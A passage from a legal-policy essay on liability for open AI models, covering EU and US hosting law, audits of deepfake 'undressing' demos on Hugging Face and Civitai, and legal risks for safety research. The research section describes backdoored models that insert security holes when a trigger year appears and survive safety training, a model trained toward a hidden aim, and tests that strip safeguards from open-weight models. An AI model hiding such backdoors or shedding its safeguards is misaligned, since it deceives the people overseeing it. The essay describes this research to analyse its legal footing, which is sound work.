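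That argument works well for sellers, who can raise their prices to cover the cost of injuries, but badly for people who give models away. Suppose 10,000 people each get 20 dollars' worth of use from one of Ana's free models, and the expected cost of injuries is 5,000 dollars. The model is worth 200,000 dollars to its users, so society gains from it. Ana receives none of that value, but under strict liability she would bear the whole 5,000 dollars. It would be sensible for her not to publish, and users would then lose far more than the injuries would have cost.

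Strict liability would also do little about the worst actors. Gomes argues that liability encourages commercial actors to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed, and that restricting open models without a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored channels. An anonymous uploader with no assets has much less to fear from a lawsuit than a volunteer who uses their real name and owns a house.

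These objections are weaker for a lab that publishes weights to win customers, or a company that runs a volunteer's model for the public, because both gain commercially and can insure themselves. Congress could keep the AI LEAD Act's strict liability for them and limit volunteers' liability to negligence by adding the old requirement that a defendant be in the business of distributing such products. Someone who ran Ben's merge on their own laptop and followed a wrong dose it gave would then have to prove that Ben was careless, as they would have to in most of Europe.

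## What hosting platforms must do

The user would sue the Hub first, and the Hub's obligations depend on what it did with Chloe's file. A hub can store a model that nobody on its staff has ever looked at. It can also run the model, put its own logo above the answers and charge for them. The EU and US hosting rules grew out of the message boards and rented server space of the 1990s web, so they suit storing a model well but are a poor fit for running one as a paid service.

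### From storing files to selling answers

A hub is least involved when it stores a model, because the uploader chooses the file and writes the page. It is more involved when it ranks models, since a model at the top of a "trending" list reaches far more people than it would on the fortieth page of results. A model page can also display sample outputs, such as an image model's pictures. The uploader normally supplies these, though the hub could generate them.

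Running a demo is a bigger step because the hub's own processors generate the answer. A hub can also sell access. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how these sites govern uploads, describes how Hugging Face charges by the hour for the hardware behind demos and sells a service that deploys models on its own infrastructure.

| What the Hub does with Chloe's model | EU position | US position |
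|---|---|---|
| Stores the file | Exempt until it knows of something illegal, then must act quickly | Section 230 defeats most state-law claims, even after a complaint |
| Ranks or recommends it | Probably exempt if the ranking is automatic; at risk if staff promote it | Appeals courts disagree |
| Shows sample outputs | Exempt for the uploader's images, not for its own | Must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |
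| Runs a demo | Probably exempt for a demo Chloe wrote, not for its own chat box | Open to argument |
| Sells access | Little protection if it sells the answers as its own service | Little protection if it sells the answers as its own service |

Whether a platform counts as a host depends more on its control over the model than on whether it charges money. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google France* (2010) that a service does not lose the hosting exemption just because it charges. A hub that rents processors to Chloe can therefore still be a host. If it sells visitors a medical assistant that it built from her file, it is supplying its own product, and the payment makes that supply clearly commercial.

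### Knowledge and notices under the Digital Services Act

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for information that a user asked it to store. The protection applies if the host does not actually know of illegal content or, once it knows, quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that loses this protection is not automatically liable, because the claimant still needs a ground for suing, such as negligence under national law.

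Anyone can give a host this knowledge by sending a notice. Under Article 16, a notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, identify the sender (except in reports of child sexual abuse and similar crimes) and confirm that the sender believes the notice is accurate. The notice gives the host actual knowledge if a careful host could tell from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide promptly and fairly, though the Act sets no deadline in hours, and must give the uploader reasons if it removes the file.

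This system covers illegal content, and dangerous content is not always illegal. If a nurse tells the Hub that Ben's merge recommends lethal doses, the Digital Services Act may not oblige the Hub to remove the file. Ben gave the merge away, so it probably breaks no product law, and giving a wrong answer is not obviously illegal either. Ignoring the nurse would still badly weaken the Hub's defence in a negligence case over a demo that it runs itself. A notice about Ana's undressing adapter is stronger if it points to sample images whose publication is a crime. If the notice concerns only the adapter file, much depends on whether the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems covers weights on their own.

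In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a platform keeps its exemption even if it knows in general that some users share illegal material. A headline about deepfakes on a hub therefore doesn't give the hub legal knowledge of any particular file, but a list of web addresses does. The Court also held that automatic search and recommendations do not prove knowledge of particular content. However, under *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a host that takes an active role, such as promoting particular offers, can lose the exemption. An automatic "trending" list is probably safe, but a staff recommendation praising Chloe's model probably isn't.

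Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store, and Article 7 lets hosts search for illegal content voluntarily without losing their protection from liability. Courts can still order targeted blocking. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), which concerned insults against an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content, and equivalent content if the host does not have to make its own assessment of each item. By analogy, a court could order a hub to block exact re-uploads of an illegal adapter.

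Data protection law may require more. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), someone had posted a fake advertisement on an online marketplace presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace operator was itself responsible under data protection law, had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. A model page with nude sample images of a named woman raises a similar problem. It is unclear how far courts will extend the ruling beyond advertising sites, but a hub that waits for complaints about such pages is taking a legal risk.

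Demos are harder to classify. The recitals of the Digital Services Act give cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting, so a hub that runs a program Chloe wrote has a fair claim to the exemption. The AI Act expressly leaves that exemption intact. A chat box that the Hub designed and attached to her page is different because it is the Hub's own service, and nobody asked the Hub to store it.

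### Extra duties for the largest platforms

A host that also shares users' uploads with the public counts as an online platform and, unless it is a small business, has further duties. It must let uploaders appeal against removals, give priority to notices from officially approved "trusted flaggers", explain how its recommendations work, and, after a warning, suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

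The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights and risks of gender-based violence, take reasonable measures against them, and pay for independent audits. Supervision also moves from national regulators to the European Commission, as Bada (2026) explains in *Bruxelles s'apprête à classer ChatGPT et Roblox parmi les plateformes à risque*. A hub of this size might have to consider filtering demos to reduce risk, even if it had received no notice about any of them.

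On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Lellouche, 2026, *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés*). None of the three is a model hub, and the Act's search engine category would not suit a site where people download weights.

Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has found platforms in breach for weak policing of what third parties upload or sell. In November it found that the shopping site Temu had done too little against illegal products (Reynaud, 2026, *Temu reconnu en infraction au Digital Services Act par Bruxelles*).

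### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

American law protects hosts more than EU law does. Section 230 provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this even when the service knew about the harmful material and left it up. If ten women told the Hub about Ana's adapter and the Hub ignored them, it would risk losing its exemption in the EU. In the US, it would probably still defeat a state-law claim over storing the file, including most claims under California's new law on sexual deepfakes.

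Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. Some courts count a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness as intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a television presenter sue on that basis over a photograph in an advertisement. The federal appeals court in California reads the exception more narrowly. An actress whose face somebody has trained an adapter to reproduce might therefore have a claim against a hosting platform in Pennsylvania that would fail in California.

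Appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's algorithmic selection of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video as the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not apply. Other appeals courts have treated recommendations as part of publishing.

Section 230 protection is least certain when the hub runs the model. The law protects a service only for information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The user who took the overdose would argue that nobody else wrote the wrong dose, and that the hub helped to create it because the hub's processors generated it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it should not cover generative AI. During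 arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-generated material might fall outside it.

The Hub would reply that Chloe supplied the model, the user supplied the question, and the Hub's computers mechanically combined the two. It could cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a court protected Google over a misleading search snippet that its software had assembled from other people's text. But Google's software only shortened existing text, while a language model composes new sentences, which strengthens the user's argument, particularly against the Hub's own chat box. If Chloe wrote the demo and the Hub merely rented her a processor, the Hub looks more like a web host and has a much better defence.

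A claimant may also avoid Section 230 by challenging the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned a feature Snap had built. A claim over the lack of a medical filter on the Hub's own chat box would be similar.

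The Take It Down Act creates a firm duty, but only for images. Sites that mainly offer a forum for users' content must let people report intimate images published without consent. The depicted person or their representative sends a signed request that locates the image and states that the depicted person did not consent. The site then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

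The statute probably covers a model hub, because users supply nearly everything on it. The hub would have to remove the sample images on Ana's page but not the adapter, because a file of numbers is not a "visual depiction". The statute also has little effect on a demo that shows its output only to the visitor who asked for it, because the hub has no published image to remove. A woman can therefore have every sample picture of herself deleted while the adapter that made them stays online and can still be used to make more.

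### Terms of service

Hubs use their terms of service to put as much of this risk as possible on uploaders. The terms usually make uploaders responsible for what they post, have them promise that they hold the necessary rights, disclaim the site's own liability, and require uploaders to indemnify the site, which means covering its losses. If the injured user won 400,000 euros from the Hub, the Hub could ask Chloe to cover that amount.

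In practice the Hub would recover only what Chloe had. If her savings were 5,000 euros, the Hub would bear the other 395,000, less anything its insurer paid. The clause could still frighten a volunteer into settling. Courts in the EU might also refuse to enforce it against Ana, because they disregard standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at a consumer's expense. Ana has a good argument that she is a consumer because she posts models as a hobby, but Chloe's argument is weaker because of her paid subscriptions.

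An indemnity, like a disclaimer, does not bind the injured person or a regulator. Terms of service help the public most by letting a hub remove things that are harmful but not clearly illegal. The Hub could take down Ben's merge after the nurse's warning under its terms alone. Under Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, it must state such rules clearly and apply them objectively and proportionately.

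Hosting platforms do not always apply their rules consistently. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden's voice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder justified one removal by saying that models made for "political purposes" broke the terms of a separate piece of software.

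### The July 2026 audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the policy's effect in three steps.

They first looked for filters. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked demos for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of the demos that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the prompts or photographs that visitors submitted. Senator Margaret Hassan later put the number of demos at nearly 500, so about 15 had a filter. Most of those used the safety checker that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion. The checker returns an error when it detects explicit content.

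A demo without a filter does little harm if its model cannot or does not make the images. The researchers therefore next identified the models behind the leading image-editing demos and gave each an AI-generated picture of a woman with the prompt "Same pose, same face, but topless". Seven of the nine models produced the image, though the researchers did not try to trick them.

For the third step, they published their own image-editing demos, which returned an error message instead of a picture, and recorded what visitors asked for. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another model, Gemma 4, classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. It classed about 790 (73%) as sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a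 minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin state several limits of their audit. It excluded private and restricted-access demos, models can misclassify, and the researchers could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Reading a demo's code can also miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as on an outside service the demo calls. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) adds that the findings do not show that every model on the site is unsafe, and that Hugging Face did not develop all the tools tested. Bouchaud and Semenzin draw no legal conclusions and do not accuse Hugging Face of being the source of the images.

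The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their demos as sexual, but the data do not support that claim very well. To protect privacy, they recorded no accounts, so a fairly small number of people could have produced many of the 1,081 entries by rewording their requests after each error message. People whom mainstream tools have turned away may also be more likely to try an unfamiliar editor on Hugging Face. Neither point does much to excuse the company, since dozens of requests to undress children in a single week are serious even if a handful of people sent them. But the 73% figure describes a few image editors and does not apply to the site's 1.5 million demos, most of which do not edit photographs.

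### What Hugging Face and the authorities did next

Senator Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, two days after the audit appeared. In the letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she relays the company's response to the magazine *Wired*. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

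Hassan asked what the company had done to test that claim and which technical limits had stopped it. She also asked what review an image editor went through before becoming public, how many demos the company had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed. Two of her questions directly concern legal responsibility. One asked Hugging Face to explain what roles the company, the demo's operator, the model's developer and any outside service play in preventing misuse. The other asked how a person depicted in an image could report the tool that made it, which the Take It Down Act does not cover. She requested answers by 20 August.

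AI Forensics answered the company's technical objection on 5 August. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a system that tests whether a demo can undress people. Looking for nudity alone would also flag lawful, consensual images and images of invented people, so one program checks the output for sexual content and another compares the face in the output with the face in the input photograph. If the output is sexual and the faces match, the demo can produce non-consensual imagery.

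Bouchaud and Faddoul found that about 46 of the 55 most popular image-editing demos (83%) used Gradio, a toolkit that usually lets another program operate the demo automatically. This partly answers the objection, raised by some people, that no single test can handle demos because they consist of arbitrary code. Their prototype found several demos that could undress people in images. They acknowledge that the cut-off for "same face" is arbitrary, that nudity detectors miss degrading images of clothed women, and that the method fails when someone types a celebrity's name instead of uploading a photograph.

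The note partly rebuts Hugging Face's claim that it could not filter every request to every demo. The prototype instead tests each demo occasionally and lets the company switch off the ones that fail. This costs much less than scanning all traffic, although a demo's author could change the code after passing the test. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reports that AI Forensics also wants central filters on demos' inputs and outputs.

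In France, Sarah El Haïry, the high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, to the police reporting service Pharos and to Arcom, the regulator that applies the Digital Services Act there (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Gorwa and Veale list Hugging Face's jurisdiction as the United States and France. If Hugging Face's main EU establishment is in France and it has fewer than 45 million EU users, Arcom is its principal supervisor. Since 2 December, the AI Act's new ban has also given national authorities a more direct rule to apply to the demos themselves.

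### Civitai and the 5,000 models that came back

Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of Civitai and Hugging Face, identified almost 35,000 models that imitate real people, most of them on Civitai.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, not from a court or regulator. The processors did not want to be linked to non-consensual pornography. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that the site deleted at least 50,000 models. But it had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short period before removal, and users organised on Discord during that time to save copies.

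Many of the copies went to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how volunteers uploaded them in batches with a custom program. They gave the files generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress's name on Hugging Face found nothing. Visitors to a separate website could enter a model's old name, old address or file hash to get sample images and a link to the copy. A journalist used that website and the Zurich researchers' list of hashes to find more than 5,000 models.

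A week after that article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still online at Hugging Face, including one that made sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. The company invited people to report such content. When Transformer sent it the models' addresses, it removed only some of them and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of them. Under EU law, specific information like these addresses can end a host's exemption from liability.

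Civitai's ban had some effect. The 5,000 models that the journalist found were about a tenth of those deleted, although other copies may exist elsewhere, and they were much harder to find because people had to know about a second website. Even so, anyone determined could still get the files, and the work of policing them had passed to a host that had not agreed to do it.

Hubs could have stopped much of this with little effort by cooperating. Civitai already had a hash for every model it deleted, and the archive's index matched models by the same hashes. If Civitai had shared its list, Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies automatically, as large platforms do with known images of child abuse. For slightly altered copies, the hub could have compared the weights instead.

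If hubs share lists of removed models, one hub's mistake would spread to the others. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, and someone might want them for satire. Hugging Face's policy did not expressly forbid models of real people, only certain uses of them. Hubs that share a list should therefore record why they removed each model and let uploaders contest entries.

### Hard to moderate, but few in number

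Gorwa and Veale argue that models are among the hardest things any platform has had to moderate. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model is partly a store of content, because it can memorise pieces of its training data, and partly a tool whose uses depend on whoever runs it. One study they cite found that the language model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If users can easily extract an illegal text or image from a model, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed copy of that content, and a host that ignores a notice about it could be liable.

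More often, a model does not repeat anything exactly. It can combine scattered facts into a profile of a private person, or imitate a voice saying words it has no recording of. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction, and point out that a hub may not discover the problem until many people are using the model. Hubs rarely know what a model has learned. In 2024, Gorwa and Veale concluded that hubs were operating without clear legal guidance.

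Hugging Face was a young company working out its rules under pressure when it had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's hate-filled /pol/ board, used the model to post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, first proposed keeping the file up with stronger warnings and switching off the demo. Staff later blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and people might want this one for research on detecting hate speech.

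The opposing argument rests on there being few hubs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which a few developers and distribution sites stand between the base models and a very large number of users. Variants of one family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, made up 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41% of the results for other video models. The paper uses sexual content in general as a stand-in for abuse, which is only a rough guide. It argues that sites that do not look for models built for abuse foreseeably make the harm worse, and that even imperfect obstacles reduce it.

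Experience with other bottlenecks is mixed. Apple and Google control nearly all phone apps and forbid undressing apps, yet Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 of them available to test accounts registered to a 13-year-old. Apps that the companies removed kept working on phones that already had them, just as downloaded model weights keep working after a platform removes them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that undressing tools were as entrenched as ever after MrDeepFakes, a major site for sharing fake pornography, closed. Controlling a bottleneck helps only if its owner enforces the rules and the trade cannot move elsewhere.

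The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gorwa and Veale themselves call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint", and they want hubs to become a careful and proportionate point of access for regulators. The difficulties they raise mostly concern stored files, where the hub has to guess how strangers will use a general tool. These difficulties apply much less to demos, because the hub can see what goes in and comes out, test the program before promoting it, and switch it off for everyone at once. An adapter whose sample images show a named woman undressed is also an easy case, because its page already shows what it is for.

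It is therefore reasonable to expect a hub to test the demos it runs, act on specific reports about stored files, and block known copies of files it has removed. It is unreasonable to expect it to judge each of three million models in advance, and a rule requiring this would probably push a small hub to close or to delete anything unusual. Such a rule would also not reach every service. Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 list of marketplaces already included Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer service with no known location and no content policy, and such a network may have no operator to receive a notice.

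## Effects on safety research and volunteer work

Some safety researchers deliberately train models to behave badly so they can study them, and a hub that deleted anything unusual would delete these models too. Laws aimed at sellers and abusers can also cover this research, and fear of those laws can deter people even when the laws don't apply to them.

### Research that depends on altered models

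A researcher who wants to find out whether safety training removes a hidden fault first needs a model with a known fault. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 the company asked four teams to investigate a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while the team that could only send the model questions did not.

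Fine-tuning of this kind takes far too little compute to make anyone a provider under the AI Act's one-third test. The larger risk is that the model spreads. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published a set of badly behaved models for research, including some trained on bad medical advice. Suppose the unnamed second parent model in Ben's merge was a university's model of this kind. If its page stated plainly that the model gives dangerous answers, Ben was careless to merge it, and the university has a good defence. If the page gave only a code name, the injured user could argue that the university should have foreseen that strangers would download the model and build on it.

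Other researchers test how well a model's safeguards hold. Casper and colleagues want developers to test open-weight models under realistic tampering, because people will alter the models after release. No safeguard survives unlimited retraining, so it is useful to measure how much effort it takes to defeat one. Testing produces a copy of the model with weakened safeguards, but the tester can normally delete it and publish only the measurements.

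A model's licence may be the main legal obstacle to these tests. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids intentionally removing safety measures. Hacker and Holweg propose treating jailbreaking as a substantial change, which could also make the tester a provider if they posted the weakened copy.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers, often by changing some of its weights and observing the effect. They may publish the altered model so that others can repeat the experiment. This work raises few legal problems if the model's page explains the change. Because it requires access to a model's weights, it depends on developers releasing them. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

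Audits of hosted tools carry the most legal risk, because the auditor uses someone else's computers and may produce illegal images. For this reason, AI Forensics had to take legal care when it audited Hugging Face, and it tested image editors on an AI-generated woman rather than a real one.

### Whether publication ends the AI Act's research exclusions

The AI Act has two general exclusions for research, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their current wording. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

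The Act's two research exclusions together cover most laboratory work. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(8) as covering the work before a company starts using a system internally. After that, on his reading, the system stays outside the Act only if the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. A company can therefore study a misbehaving model in its lab, but it would probably lose the exclusion if staff also used the model for routine work.

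Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that uploading a model to a public repository can end both research exclusions. Article 2(6) covers only putting a model into service (direct supply or one's own use), not placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) stops applying once a model reaches the market. An upload that anyone can download looks more like placing on the market than like direct supply to a colleague.

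Researchers face conflicting expectations from two leading machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS encourages authors to publish their code and models, while ICML's research ethics policy requires compliance with the AI Act.

A university can reply that it isn't engaged in commercial activity, which the Act's definition of placing on the market requires. Wernick and Meding reject this argument because the Act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public authorities. They say a narrow reading of "commercial" would defeat the Act's purpose by leaving public bodies out. But a public body that uses its own system puts it into service, which requires no commercial activity. The Act can therefore cover public bodies without treating every academic upload as commerce. The university seems to have the better argument on the wording, but the European Commission's guidelines on uploads to public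 hubs make no exception for academics or hobbyists.

Losing the exclusion changes nothing unless the Act then imposes a duty, and for most research derivatives it doesn't. If the university posts the weights of its fine-tuned medical model, the lab that trained the original is still the only provider, and the university owes nothing under the rules for general-purpose models. The question has practical consequences in four other cases:

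- The researchers train a general-purpose model from scratch. At the Commission's sample rate for one processor and two euros an hour, reaching 10^23 FLOP costs about 112,000 euros, which a research grant could cover.
- They add a public demo, which brings in the transparency duties of Article 50.
- They publish a complete system for a high-risk use, such as marking exams or selecting job applicants.
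- They publish a system that Article 5 bans.

Recital 109 states that the duties should not extend to people who develop or use models for scientific research, but a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack.

Wernick and Meding suggest three ways to reduce the risk. Researchers could publish only a model's weights, since the high-risk rules apply to AI systems, not to weights alone. They could also state that the model is intended for scientific research, or use a licence that limits what others may do with it. However, a research-only licence disqualifies a general-purpose model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. Losing the exemption matters to a university that trained its own model, but not to one that only fine-tuned somebody else's.

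Wernick and Meding see very little room for research on banned systems, beyond examining them. The ban on undressing tools leaves somewhat more room because its wording covers only images of identifiable people who have not consented. An auditor can stay outside the ban by testing with invented faces or with photographs of adults who have given explicit consent.

### Tests that could produce child abuse images

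The law on child sexual abuse material also covers wholly synthetic images, so using invented faces doesn't protect an auditor who tests whether a model will produce it. If a safeguard fails during a test, the tester may have committed a serious crime.

The EU ban makes an exception where national law accepts that someone acted with a legal right. Recital 13, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the example of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and evaluation "for the purpose of assessing the system's compliance with the prohibition". This would fit a host testing its own demos or an auditor checking a suspicious one. Someone generating images to train a detection program has a weaker claim, because that is not a compliance test.

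The larger gap is that the exception depends on national law, because the recital doesn't itself create a defence. An auditor in Lisbon may be legally protected while a colleague who runs the same test in another member state is not. A careful auditor would get written confirmation from the national authorities before testing.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a power, through its Crime and Policing Bill, to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test whether models can produce child abuse images. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It gives authorised organisations more certainty than the EU recital does, but it doesn't protect independent researchers without authorisation. American federal law has no general research exception for child abuse images.

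Researchers who find such a fault by accident get little help with reporting it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by companies, security agencies and incident databases. Only one, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on child abuse material, and only three accepted anonymous reports. A researcher who attaches an image as evidence may commit another offence by sending it.

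### American computer-crime and copyright law

Audits of hosted tools also raise the question of unauthorised access to a computer, which is a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination, a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research.

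That policy concerns security flaws, so it is poorly suited to research on whether a chatbot recommends lethal doses. It also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, though a minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks that control access to protected works. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. In October 2024 it rejected one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes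 the rejection as partly positive, because the final rule clarified that common research techniques do not violate section 1201.

The next exemption round opened on 9 June 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026), and petitions were due by 24 August. Any exemptions from it will run from 2027 to 2030. The outcome matters little for research on open-weight models, because people who download published weights have no access controls to bypass.

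### Evidence that people hold back

There is good evidence that companies' terms of service obstruct audits of hosted tools, but much less that EU law has stopped volunteers from publishing models.

Surveys of open-source developers provide little evidence on whether fear of legal liability deters them. The 2025 survey on the Cyber Resilience Act measured how familiar respondents were with the law, not how many had stopped a project or moved it elsewhere. Open-source foundations warned during the negotiations that the Act would discourage volunteers, but they were commenting on drafts, and the final text added the lighter rules for stewards.

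The best-known evidence from AI researchers is a March 2024 open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, that asked companies to protect independent evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so a researcher could not try to defeat the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a threat to national security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says such terms suppress research through the threat of bans or legal action.

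The terms are documented, but the number of signatures doesn't measure how much research the terms prevented. People who care about the issue are the most likely to sign, and a signature doesn't show that the signer ever gave up a study. The letter also concerned hosted services. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights keep their access even if a company closes their account, so anything that discouraged open-weight releases would push more safety research onto services whose terms restrict it.

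The consultation by Longpre and colleagues has the same limits. They spoke to 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025 and found that many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. They infer that unclear rules may make researchers hesitate. But they chose the experts to help design a reporting form, so the sample can't show how common this hesitation is.

Older research on security testing offers a comparison. In a 2016 US government-backed survey of roughly 400 security researchers, 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92% said they generally coordinated disclosure with someone, so most of those who feared legal action had evidently kept working.

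Documented cases show what legal pressure can do:

- In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on music copy protection after the recording industry threatened him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. His team presented it a few months later.
- Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could closely reproduce stills from films.
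- In December 2023 LAION, a German non-profit, took down a list of more than five billion image links that developers used to train image models. Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child abuse images in it. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

These cases show that legal threats and platform rules can stop work, but not how often they do, and cases in which a researcher quietly chose a safer topic leave no record. The LAION case also shows that a withdrawal can improve the published work.

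Wernick and Meding estimate a more than 50% chance that the AI Act will affect research, by analogy with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They note that the GDPR caused difficulties for medical research, and that only about a sixth of doctors in one study felt very familiar with it long after it took effect. The analogy is reasonable, but the probability is their judgement rather than a calculation.

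Counting what people publish avoids the weaknesses of self-reports. Economists who did this for the same regulation, using data on 4.1 million Android apps, concluded that it had driven about a third of the available apps off the store and halved the number of new ones. This finding may not carry over to volunteers who share models, because app developers had duties under that law, while most of these volunteers have none under the EU's product rules.

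A rough version of that count for models shows no such fall. Hugging Face grew from 1.88 million models in August 2025, when the AI Act's model rules began to apply, to 2.9 million in July 2026, or about 93,000 a month. From July to late October it added roughly 290,000 more, close to 90,000 a month, although the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began in September. The count covers the whole world and does not measure quality, so a small group of careful European volunteers could have stopped publishing without visibly changing it.

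### Mistaken fears and intended deterrence

Some volunteers will stop because they misread the law. Ana has no obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act, but if she read only that fines can reach millions of euros, she might still take her models down. Paying a lawyer to reassure her could easily cost more than the 100 euros a month she has left over. Wernick and Meding expect university legal departments to err on the side of caution too, even where publishing a model would be lawful.

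Clear guidance from the authorities would correct misunderstandings of the law better than a wider exemption, which would be just as easy to misread. But some fears of liability are justified, because a volunteer can still face a negligence claim in Germany or California, and guidance on product law cannot remove that risk.

Lawmakers also want to deter some uploads. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. If a developer removes an adapter that undresses people in photos from a hub for fear of a fine, the law has worked as intended. Shultz and colleagues want to go further by imposing duties of care on hosts and payment providers and creating a British-style offence of failing to prevent the harm. Any count of withdrawn models therefore needs to separate abusive tools from research and ordinary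 hobby work.

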